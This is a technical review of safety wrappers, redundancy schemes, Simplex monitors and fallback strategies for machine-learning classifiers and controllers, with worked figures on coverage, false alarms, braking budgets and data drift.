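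After an output has been blocked, a second attempt needs a different classifier or a different image. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, gave a trained network one image 10,000 times and got the same result every time.

### Recovery blocks built from classifiers

Randell's recovery block ran spare programs until one passed a test. Zoppi and colleagues adapted this design by replacing the programs with classifiers, each with its own wrapper. Their block runs the classifiers in a fixed order and delivers the first prediction that a wrapper accepts. If all the wrappers reject, the block also rejects.

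The following example uses invented numbers. A strict sign reader and a lenient one each process the same 1,000 images.

| | Images | Strict reader | Lenient reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer | 700 | 695 right, 5 wrong | 675 right, 25 wrong |
| Only the lenient reader answers | 280 | Rejects | 225 right, 55 wrong |
| Neither answers | 20 | Rejects | Rejects |

If the strict reader runs first, it answers 700 images and passes the other 300 to the lenient reader. If the lenient reader runs first, the strict reader gets only the 20 hardest images and rejects them all.

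| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader alone | 695 | 5 | 300 |
| Lenient reader alone | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Strict reader first | 920 | 60 | 20 |
| Lenient reader first | 900 | 80 | 20 |

The block does no better than the lenient reader alone if the lenient reader goes first. Both orders reject the same 20 images, because the block rejects an image only if both readers reject it. The order affects only the 700 images that both readers would answer. On those images, the strict reader makes 5 errors and the lenient reader makes 25.

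Even in the right order, the block makes 60 errors, while the strict reader alone makes 5. The second stage turned 280 rejections into 225 right answers and 55 wrong ones. In Chow's terms, this is worthwhile only if an error is less than about five times as bad as a rejection (280/55). The lenient reader is wrong on 18% of the images it receives from the strict reader (55 of 300), compared with 8% of all images. Images that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for another, so developers should test the second stage on the first stage's rejections.

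Zoppi and colleagues recommend starting with classifiers that let few errors through, even if they reject a lot, and ending with ones that seldom reject. In their own experiments on tabular data, they sorted the classifiers by rejection rate alone. These are averages over their three datasets:

| Position in the block | Main classifier | Rejected | Wrong, as a share of all records | Wrong, as a share of answers (calculated) |
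|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression | 35.2% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | XGBoost | 16.9% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 | Random forest | 15.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | Decision tree | 13.8% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Logistic regression rejects the most records, but it has the highest error rate on those it accepts. The later stages receive only the records it rejects, so they can't correct these errors, and the whole block must be wrong on at least 2.9% of records. The wrapped decision tree would have been wrong on 1.6% by itself, so it was probably a better choice for the first stage.

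Zoppi and colleagues suggest running fast classifiers first to keep the average time low, which can mean using a different order. If the strict reader takes 40 milliseconds and the lenient one takes 10, the average is 43 milliseconds with the strict reader first and 10.8 with the lenient reader first. But the worst case, which a car's designers have to plan for, is 50 milliseconds in both orders.

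### Voting, weighted voting and stacking

A voting system runs all its classifiers on every input. Under a k-out-of-n rule, it delivers a label if at least k of the n classifiers return it, and otherwise rejects the input. If there are only two classes and three classifiers that always answer, at least two will always agree, so a two-out-of-three vote never rejects. To get rejections, the designer must require all three to agree or let individual classifiers abstain.

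Doran and Reif tested the smallest possible vote, in which two neural networks must agree, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Fully connected networks were wrong on 1.60% or 1.51% of the images, depending on the version. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, were wrong on 0.42% or 0.49%.

| Pair | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
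| One of each kind | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
| Two convolutional networks | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |

Two fully connected networks made so many of the same mistakes that voting removed less than a third of their errors. Pairing two convolutional networks, or one network of each type, left about half as many errors as the better convolutional network made alone. The mixed pair left more than three times as many images undecided as the convolutional pair and was almost no safer.

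In weighted voting, some classifiers count for more than others. Zoppi and colleagues gave each of five classifiers a weight of $1 - \varepsilon_w$, the probability that it doesn't deliver a wrong label. On tabular data, their weights ranged only from 0.90 to 0.98. Any three of the classifiers therefore outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote can differ from a plain majority only when some classifiers abstain. A designer who wants accuracy to count for more could use the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is the best weight for two classes if errors are independent. A classifier that is wrong 2% of the time would then count almost twice as much as one that is wrong 10% of the time. Weights can also change with each input, for example with each classifier's confidence.

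Stacking replaces the voting rule with another trained classifier. For five wrapped classifiers, it receives ten numbers, one output and one trust score from each. It can't start until all five have finished, so it adds delay. Zoppi and colleagues used a random forest as the stacking classifier after simpler models performed badly. On equipment failures, it learned to treat rejections as anomalies, which worked only because there were two classes. If a speed-sign reader rejects "80", the rejection doesn't show which of the other limits is right.

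### Two measures of diversity

All of these arrangements depend on classifiers making different mistakes. Zoppi and colleagues use two older measures to choose combinations. For classifiers $a$ and $b$ and a test set of $N$ inputs $x$ with true labels $y$, disagreement is the share of inputs on which they return different labels, and double fault is the share on which both are wrong:

$$\mathrm{DIS} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : a(x) \neq b(x)\}, \qquad \mathrm{DF} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : a(x) \neq y \text{ and } b(x) \neq y\}$$

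The formulas printed in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* leave out the division by $N$, although its text defines both measures as shares.

Doran and Reif don't report the rate of double faults, but it can be calculated from their figures. In the mixed pair, one network was right on 98.40% of images, the other on 99.58%, and both on 98.23%. At least one was therefore right on 99.75%, and both were wrong on the remaining 0.25%.

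| Pair | Disagreement | Double fault | Double fault if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 0.73% | 1.26% | 0.024% |
| One of each kind | 1.58% | 0.25% | 0.007% |
| Two convolutional networks | 0.46% | 0.24% | 0.002% |

In the mixed pair, both networks failed on 25 images in 10,000, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such failure. Multiplying two classifiers' error rates can therefore underestimate how often both fail by a factor of dozens.

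Zoppi and colleagues advise designers to minimise double fault and maximise disagreement. Maximising disagreement calls for care, because the mixed pair in the table has the highest disagreement but no lower double fault than the pair of convolutional networks. Most of its extra disagreement comes from cases where the fully connected network is wrong and the convolutional one is right, and each such case ends in a needless rejection.

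The paper treats "reject" as one more class when measuring disagreement, so a classifier that rejects 13.8% of records must disagree at least that often with one that never rejects. The paper's table gives 5% for such a pair, so the researchers must have calculated that figure another way. They also define a double-reject measure for inputs that both classifiers reject. In a two-stage recovery block, the share of all inputs that both reject is the block's rejection rate, which is 2% for the two sign readers.

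### Simplex

A recovery block has to check whether an output is good enough to use, but when a controller balances or steers a machine, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular command is correct. The Simplex architecture does not require that judgment. Engineers proposed it in the 1990s for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and Lui Sha of the University of Illinois explained the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

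Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine and does not have to be proven safe, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that selects which one runs the machine. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, with a verified bubble sort as the backup. The fast program may only rearrange items, not add, delete or change them, so it can't return 2, 2, 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, a mistake that would have passed Randell's test. Because of this restriction, checking that the items are in order is enough to prove that the result is correct. If they aren't in order, or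 if the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

A controller's commands don't have such a test. Sha's approach is to carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the machine will remain in a state from which the backup can recover. The monitor rejects any command that might take the machine out of those states. The high-performance controller may therefore be wrong many times without being replaced.

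Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Engineers understand the 747's control laws well, so little about them remains to be checked, even though they aren't simple in the everyday sense.

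Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise Sha's argument that dividing a development budget among diverse versions can make a system either more or less reliable, and that the system needs a simple, reliable core for its critical functions. Relying on such a core is a different approach from adding classifiers to a vote. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the core, that the core runs on time, and that it works despite all the faults the designers have assumed.

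### The time budget

A backup that starts too late is useless, however well engineers have verified it. The monitor has to detect the problem, the system has to switch, and the backup has to bring the machine to safety before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{switching}} + t_{\text{recovery}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

For a car whose fallback is to brake to a halt, it is easier to work with distances. The car travels at its full speed $v$ during detection and switching and then slows at a constant rate $a$, so it needs

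$$d = v\,(t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{switching}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose detection takes 0.2 seconds and switching 0.1, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Total, dry road | Total, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 20.2 m | 36.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.3 m | 72.6 m | 136.9 m |

The budget also shows how long the car can keep trying to read a sign. Suppose a wrapper rejects a label 80 metres before a stop sign, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. The car must start the fallback 20.2 metres before the sign, which leaves 59.8 metres, or about 4.3 seconds, for further attempts. At 30 frames a second, that is about 129 more images. If none of them produces an accepted label, the car has to brake, even though the next image might have been clear. A real car would need an extra margin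 because brakes and roads vary.

A monitor for this car therefore can't switch to the fallback at a fixed distance. At 100 km/h, switching with only 20 metres left would be more than 50 metres too late.

### Simplex on a pendulum

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two machines that use a neural network as the high-performance controller. They had described the design in a 2025 preprint of the same title.

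Each of the two machines runs two "domains" on a single chip, and each domain has its own operating system. The rich domain contains the neural network and a full version of Linux, which the researchers treat as untrustworthy. The safe domain contains the monitor and the backup, and it alone controls the motors. A hypervisor called CLARE keeps the domains apart by giving each its own processors and memory, and they exchange data only through channels that the hypervisor manages. If the network crashes or an attacker takes over Linux, the safe domain should keep running. Three of the seven authors have a financial interest in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

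The pendulum is a pole that swings freely at the end of a horizontal arm, and a motor must move the arm to keep the pole upright. The monitor doesn't examine the neural network. It watches the positions and speeds of the arm and the pole, which together form the state $x$, and computes a single number from them:

$$\text{instability index} = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

The matrix $P$ defines an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the balanced position. Inside it, where the index is below 1, the backup should be able to rebalance the pole. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup. It doesn't return control to the network until the index falls below 0.1, because a single limit for both decisions could make the system switch rapidly between controllers. After a hard push, for example, the backup would still be in control when the index had fallen to 0.2.

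The monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived from the neural network, which detects a late or frozen Linux domain. The check matters because the controller must act every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the full trip through the neural network and back took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest met the deadline by only 0.024 milliseconds. Computing the instability index never took more than 0.0004 milliseconds.

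In the published example, someone pushed the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which rebalanced the pole, and then the network took over again. Nesti and colleagues don't report how many pushes they tried or how often the backup succeeded, so the example shows that the mechanism can work, but not how reliably.

The guarantee also has a gap, because a bad command can move the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state and switch to the backup before it occurs. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because the timing was tight and because their ellipsoid covers only part of the region from which the backup can recover. They sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, changing the pendulum's parameters by up to 5%, and found no state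 that the backup couldn't handle, though they acknowledge that such sampling doesn't prove there are none.

### Simplex on a rover

The second machine is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns. A lidar measures the distance to the front and diagonally to each side, and the rover's neural network uses these three distances to set the speed and direction. The monitor uses the same distances to define safety zones.

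| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| No obstacle nearby | The network's command applies unchanged |
| Z1, the outermost zone | Speed limit of 1.5 m/s |
| Z2 | Speed limit of 1 m/s |
| Z3, the innermost zone | Stop, until a human operator confirms that the rover may continue |

This response is gentler than switching completely to the backup. In Z1 and Z2, the network still steers and the backup only limits the speed, which shortens the braking distance if a stop is needed.

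The researchers reported that in an ordinary run, the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. When they made it drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, the zones slowed it and it stopped before the wall. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle. That time excludes braking, and at 3 m/s the rover would travel 30 centimetres in one cycle before it began to brake.

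In the last test, the researchers simulated an attack by doubling the network's commands with a multiplier they had built in for the purpose, so that the rover could travel at up to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and entered the zones several times, but the monitor capped its speed and it finished the course without a stop. This tested the speed limits but not whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor.

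The researchers kept the side zones small because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justify this partly by saying that the network's output never exceeds 1 m/s, but it did in the simulated attack. Although the rover didn't hit a wall in the reported run, this is a weakness, because a safety margin shouldn't depend on the component it guards against working correctly.

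The rover's safe domain is also less simple than Sha's principle requires. It runs a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux, a robotics framework and the equipment suppliers' ready-made drivers, and it needs two processor cores, whereas the pendulum's safe domain ran on a small real-time operating system and needed one. Nesti and colleagues report that the framework sometimes behaved unexpectedly, which they attribute to its intricate code. All this software would be far harder to verify than a bubble sort.

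These monitors and wrappers like SPROUT catch different sets of errors. A monitor that measures distances would stop a car before it hit a lorry, whatever mistake caused the danger. But if the sign reader returned "80" on an empty street with a limit of 30, the monitor would not detect the error.

### Trains, cars and aircraft

A fallback needs a safe state to aim for, and this differs between kinds of vehicle.

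| | Usual safe state | How long the fallback must work |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Standing still | Until the train has stopped |
| Car | Standing still, if the place and the traffic allow it | Until the car has stopped somewhere safe or a driver has taken over |
| Aircraft | None in the air | Until it has landed |

For a train, the main design question is how many consecutive rejections should trigger the brakes. Suppose a component delivers ten outputs a second and its wrapper rejects 5% of them at random. Braking after three consecutive rejections would stop the train about four times an hour, while braking after five would stop it about once in 94 hours. Five rejections take half a second, in which a train at 160 km/h travels 22 metres, a short distance compared with its braking distance. Real rejections come in clusters, for example in fog or in a tunnel, so stops would be more frequent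 than these figures.

A car can't stop every time an output is blocked. Stopping is harmless in a quiet side street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. The fallback therefore needs information about the car's surroundings, such as whether another vehicle is close behind and whether there is a hard shoulder. Each additional input makes the fallback more complicated and harder to verify. A graded response like the rover's speed limits helps, because slowing down early is safe in more situations than stopping.

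An aircraft's fallback has to do the essential part of the job itself, possibly for hours, as the secondary controller on the Boeing 777 can. It is therefore by far the most expensive of the three to build. A designer who can't provide such a fallback gains little from a wrapper that blocks outputs, and may prefer one that corrects them, as in the collision-avoidance networks for drones.

### Handing over to a person

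The most obvious fallback is often a person. The experiments of Zoppi and colleagues end when an output is rejected and don't measure how drivers respond to an alert. The rover's operator acts only after the rover has stopped, when there is no hurry. Neither study therefore shows how long a person needs to take over a moving vehicle.

The time budget shows how much this number matters. The table below assumes a dry road, 0.2 seconds for detection and a driver who brakes as hard as the computer would. The takeover times are also assumed, not measured.

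| Time to take over | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Distance to stop from 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (automatic) | 20 m | 73 m |
| 2 s | 47 m | 125 m |
| 5 s | 88 m | 209 m |
| 10 s | 158 m | 348 m |

If the wrapper rejects a label 80 metres before a stop sign, a driver at 50 km/h has about 4.4 seconds to take over. To rely on the driver as a fallback, the manufacturer would need trials showing that nearly all drivers can take over in that time, including those who were looking at a phone when the alert sounded. An average takeover time isn't enough, because the slowest drivers will miss the sign. A human can't be the fallback for a pendulum that needs a new command every 4 milliseconds.

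A person is also a component that nobody can verify. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The drug can be lethal, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses it. The same reasoning applies to a driver who responds to an alert by steering the wrong way. It is safer for the car to start slowing down as soon as it sounds the alert, so that a late response leads to a delay rather than an accident.

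In intrusion detection, analysts usually have enough time to examine a rejected record, but there may be too few analysts to examine them all. The input check that caught most of the unknown attacks in the CICIDS18 dataset would reject about 71,000 records a day on a network that produces a million. At five minutes each, examining them would take about 5,900 hours, a full day's work for about 740 analysts.

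## When does a wrapper miss errors or do harm?

A wrong output reaches the rest of the system only if the component errs and the wrapper also fails to reject the result:

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{component wrong}) \times P(\text{wrapper misses} \mid \text{component wrong})$$

The second factor is one minus the coverage, and it depends on the component as well as the wrapper. If developers test a wrapper without the component, by attaching wrong labels to random road images and counting how many get through, they measure the miss rate for those planted errors, but the component's own errors may be of a different kind.

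### Shared weaknesses

Suppose that snow causes trouble for both a sign reader and its wrapper. The developers have 10,000 images.

| | Images | Reader's own errors | Planted wrong labels that the wrapper misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 500 | 50 | All |
| Clear weather | 9,500 | 50 | None |

In separate tests, the reader is wrong on 1% of images and the wrapper misses 5% of planted errors. If these failures were independent, five in 10,000 images would produce an undetected error. In fact, the wrapper misses all 50 of the reader's errors in snow, ten times as many.

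The same thing can be written as a formula. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the component errs under conditions $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the wrapper would miss an error there. Averaged over all conditions, the probability of an undetected error is

$$E[p\,m] = E[p]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(p, m)$$

In the example, the product of the two averages is 0.0005 and the covariance adds 0.0045. The covariance can also be negative, as a designer would hope, if the wrapper works best where the component is weakest. Multiplying the averages then overstates the risk.

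Wrappers that rely on the classifier's own probabilities are especially likely to share its weaknesses. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied this for image classifiers, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their networks represents each image as 768 numbers, called features, just before it computes its class scores. The top class probability reduces these features to a single number, so around any given image, small changes to the features in 767 of 768 independent directions leave it almost unchanged. The same is true of any smooth score that consists of one number, so this is a problem only if the features contain useful information that the top probability lacks.

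A detector often adds less to a classifier's own probabilities than testing it alone suggests. Shin and Kim compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher trust score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. When they tested one detector alone, comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved it by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the detector with the classifier's top probability, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the classifier had already used most of that information to compute its probabilities.

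Their benchmark covers five networks under 77 conditions each, mostly photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. These are average AUROC values for three of the networks:

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore (compares distances to the classes) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| MDS (distance from the classes' averages) | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
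| Deep kNN (distance to similar training images) | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's own) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Of 18 existing alternatives to the top probability tested on three networks, only one had a higher average, on one network and by 0.0002. MDS did reasonably well on two networks and worse than chance on the third, so a detector's good result with one classifier is no reason to trust it with another.

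CANARY combines the top probability with a distance computed from the part of the features that varies least across the training images. On the five main networks, it was never more than 0.0002 worse than the top probability alone, but its average gains in the table are below one percentage point. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. If mud turns a "30" into a convincing "80", any check based on the same pixels is likely to miss the error, but a speed limit stored in the car's map could still reveal it.

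### A better controller in a less safe car

Using different sensors makes shared weaknesses less likely, but the second factor still isn't a fixed property of the wrapper. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on measuring a monitor's coverage once and then, after each update to the controller, measuring only how often the new controller gets into danger. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory" and uses simulated driving to show why.

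The controller was a neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The monitor, a conventional program with its own lidar, tracked obstacles and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to one for its speed. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and used the same monitor with each. They combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 test runs per controller. Each run ended at the destination or at the first crash.

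Comparing runs with and without a monitor is difficult because a car that brakes early may never reach the situation in which it would have crashed. The researchers therefore recorded the controller's commands in a run without the monitor, then replayed the same commands with the monitor on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm.

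The table compares C2 with C5, the two safest controllers. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
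| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 was safer than C2 in all four kinds of traffic without the monitor, but with the monitor it crashed more often in all four, by 18% in the worst case. An engineer who assumed that the monitor had the same coverage for both would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

At the published rates, with twice the vehicles, C2 alone would crash 690 times in 1,000 kilometres. The monitor would prevent about 517 of these crashes and leave 173. C5 alone would crash 510 times, and the monitor would prevent 306 of these and leave 204. The extra training therefore removed about 210 crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and added about 30 that it couldn't prevent.

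The car became less safe because training also led the controller to make more mistakes of the kind that the monitor handles badly. If training had only removed preventable crashes, coverage would have fallen but the car would have been no less safe. The paper doesn't report what these mistakes were. The controller may have learned to stop for vehicles ahead, which a lidar can track easily, but taken corners faster, leaving too little time to brake for pedestrians.

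The drop in coverage is too large to be chance. The increase in crashes is less certain, because there were only 600 runs per controller at each traffic level and the paper gives no margins of error. The 4% difference in default traffic could easily be chance, though all four differences point the same way, which is some evidence of a real increase. All five controllers also come from a single course of training. C5 with the monitor was still much safer than C1 with the monitor.

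The driving was also very bad, with even C5 alone crashing about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to carry over to real cars. They claim only that the effect exists, so a safety argument can't ignore it. A coverage figure is therefore out of date as soon as developers retrain the component.

They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts during training would make the problem worse. WiseML would do something very similar, since it feeds its monitor's verdicts back into the agent's reward. After such training, the remaining dangers would increasingly be ones the monitor can't predict. The training might still be worthwhile, but the monitor's old coverage wouldn't show whether it was.

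### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. This approach assumes that a classifier is usually right about inputs that resemble its training data and usually wrong about others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is a poor substitute for detecting errors. Such a monitor rejects correct answers on unfamiliar images and accepts wrong answers on familiar ones.

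It isn't clear which inputs count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened a network's test photographs in three increasing steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any choice of where in this series the photographs become "out of distribution" is partly arbitrary. It is much clearer whether the network's label is right, as long as the photograph still has a true label.

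In their main experiment, the researchers paired each of three standard image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets contained new kinds of object, three contained altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained images manipulated to fool the network. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. The researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was easy because they knew which set each image came from.

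Even this perfect detector missed errors. Its median coverage was below 93% on new kinds of object, which should suit it best. Coverage was lower still on altered and manipulated images, where many of the predictions it rejected were correct.

Coverage also depends heavily on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images and every image of a new kind of object.

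| Test data | Errors on familiar images | Errors on new objects | Coverage of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 familiar, 10,000 new | 630 | 10,000 | 94% |
| 9,900 familiar, 100 new | 624 | 100 | 14% |

A road where one image in a hundred shows a new kind of object is closer to the second row. An operator there would learn very little from coverage above 90% on a test where half the images show new kinds of object.

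Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting the network's errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which checks activations against ranges recorded from training images, had clearly the highest coverage of errors but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They improved a simple version of it by removing the images that the network misclassified and then recording the ranges from the rest. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such outliers can widen the ranges considerably. Average coverage rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, also defines a good monitor as one that detects the network's errors.

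*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the opposite criticism of many of the same methods. They use a classifier's features or raw scores, so they detect unusual internal activity or low confidence, and they can miss an input from a different distribution that causes neither. Missing such an input is not necessarily a fault if the goal is only to catch errors.

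#### The case for rejecting a right answer

A good reply to Guérin and colleagues is that engineers approve a component for particular conditions, called its operational design domain, such as daylight landings in clear weather. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that any safety claim is conditional on these conditions, so the system must detect when it leaves them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the surrounding architecture to keep inputs from outside this domain away from the component. According to *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023), a network's output is no longer considered reliable outside its domain.

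Suppose a sign reader approved for Germany reads a Japanese sign correctly. Chow's rule requires an error probability, but nobody has measured how often the reader gets Japanese signs right, and one correct reading isn't enough to estimate it. Dario, Guérin and colleagues take this view of inputs outside the approved conditions and call the rejection of unfamiliar inputs a precautionary principle.

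The disagreement is narrower than it looks. To find out whether a monitor catches errors, developers should score it on errors, as Guérin and colleagues say. Whether to accept an unfamiliar kind of input depends on whether anyone has tested the classifier on it. If tests show that the classifier is right on 99% of Japanese signs, the developers can extend the approved conditions to include them. Until then, rejecting those signs discards some correct answers, and the evaluation should count them explicitly.

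Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, covering both kinds, on a network that finds the runway in landing images. One checked the aircraft's position and angles against the approved approach path. Another compared brightness and three other image properties with their usual ranges in training. The third examined the network's internal values. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The figures below follow from the published safety gains and availability costs.

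| Monitor | Images rejected | Coverage | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Network internals | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

The first two monitors are hardly better than random rejection, which would have a precision of 20% here, while the third is about twice as precise as random. The researchers say the three together correctly reject about half of the sources of error, but random rejection at the same rate would have caught 41%.

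The approach-path monitor can still be worth having. It enforces the conditions under which engineers approved the network, and an aircraft on a normal approach should trigger it far less often than this test set did. But it should not be counted as a way to catch errors. Dario and colleagues consider the monitored system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the detection of wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs together. A system fails if it accepts either a wrong label or any unfamiliar input, and it can use two scores with separate thresholds for the two errors. On one benchmark, using the best second score alongside the top probability reduced a combined measure of risk by about 15% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits among photographs.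 The reduction was only about 3% when they were similar photographs, which are easier to confuse with familiar inputs. These results are optimistic because the measure uses the best thresholds for the test data.

### False alarms when errors are rare

A wrapper can have high coverage even when most of the outputs it rejects are correct. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of inputs, and its wrapper rejects 90% of the errors and 1% of the correct outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the wrapper rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 999 of the 99,900 correct ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 rejected outputs, about 8%, are wrong.

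With coverage $c$, error rate $\varepsilon$ and a share $f$ of correct outputs rejected,

$$\text{rejection precision} = \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c\,\varepsilon + f\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The same wrapper looks very different on classifiers with different error rates:

| Classifier's error rate | Errors rejected per 100,000 | Correct outputs rejected | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
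| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Most published tests have error rates like those in the first two rows, but safety-critical systems need rates like those in the last two rows or lower. Higher coverage helps little, because at an error rate of 0.1%, even a wrapper that caught every error would have a precision of only 9%. For half of the wrapper's rejections to be justified, the developers would have to reduce needless rejections from one in 100 correct outputs to about one in 1,100.

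Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported this effect in slides on an earlier stage of their driving study. Between C1 and C5, the monitor's precision fell from 63% to 10%, while its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented, barely changed. Precision fell partly because there were fewer crashes to warn about and partly because the false-alarm rate doubled. These preliminary figures differ from the 2022 results, in which coverage also fell.

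In the 2022 study, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.6% of the simulation's time steps for C5 in default traffic. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 17 seconds. Even allowing for clusters of false alarms and for alerts that came just before the two-second limit, passengers would not accept a car that braked that often.

Such braking can also be dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues note that hard braking often gets test vehicles hit from behind, a risk that their simulation left out. A better controller could therefore make a car less safe in a second way, by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that prompt the monitor to brake partway through. For the classifier with 0.1% errors, the wrapper has a precision of 8%, so by Chow's cost condition it does more harm than good unless an error is at least 12 times as bad as a rejection.

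People also often ignore false alarms or switch off the device. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the 2021 slides, the car's safety brake had been disabled to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that users lose trust in a fire and smoke detection system that frequently raises false alarms.

An operator who distrusts a wrapper lowers the combined coverage of wrapper and operator. Suppose an analyst checks the 1,089 rejections, finds that about 11 in 12 are false alarms, and starts approving 40% of rejections unread. On average, 36 of the 90 rejected errors then get through, along with the 10 the wrapper missed. Coverage drops from 90% to 54%, but testing the wrapper alone would not reveal the drop.

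### Drift after deployment

All these figures also depend on the data staying the same. After deployment, cameras get dirty, road authorities introduce new signs, and a system tested in summer is used in winter. Such drift can simultaneously change the classifier's error rate, the wrapper's coverage and the share of correct outputs the wrapper rejects.

An operator can count rejections in service but usually doesn't know which labels were wrong. But Dario and colleagues' tests on artificially damaged images show that errors may rise without a rise in rejections.

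| Runway images | Network wrong | Rejected by the check on image properties | Rejected by the check on network internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

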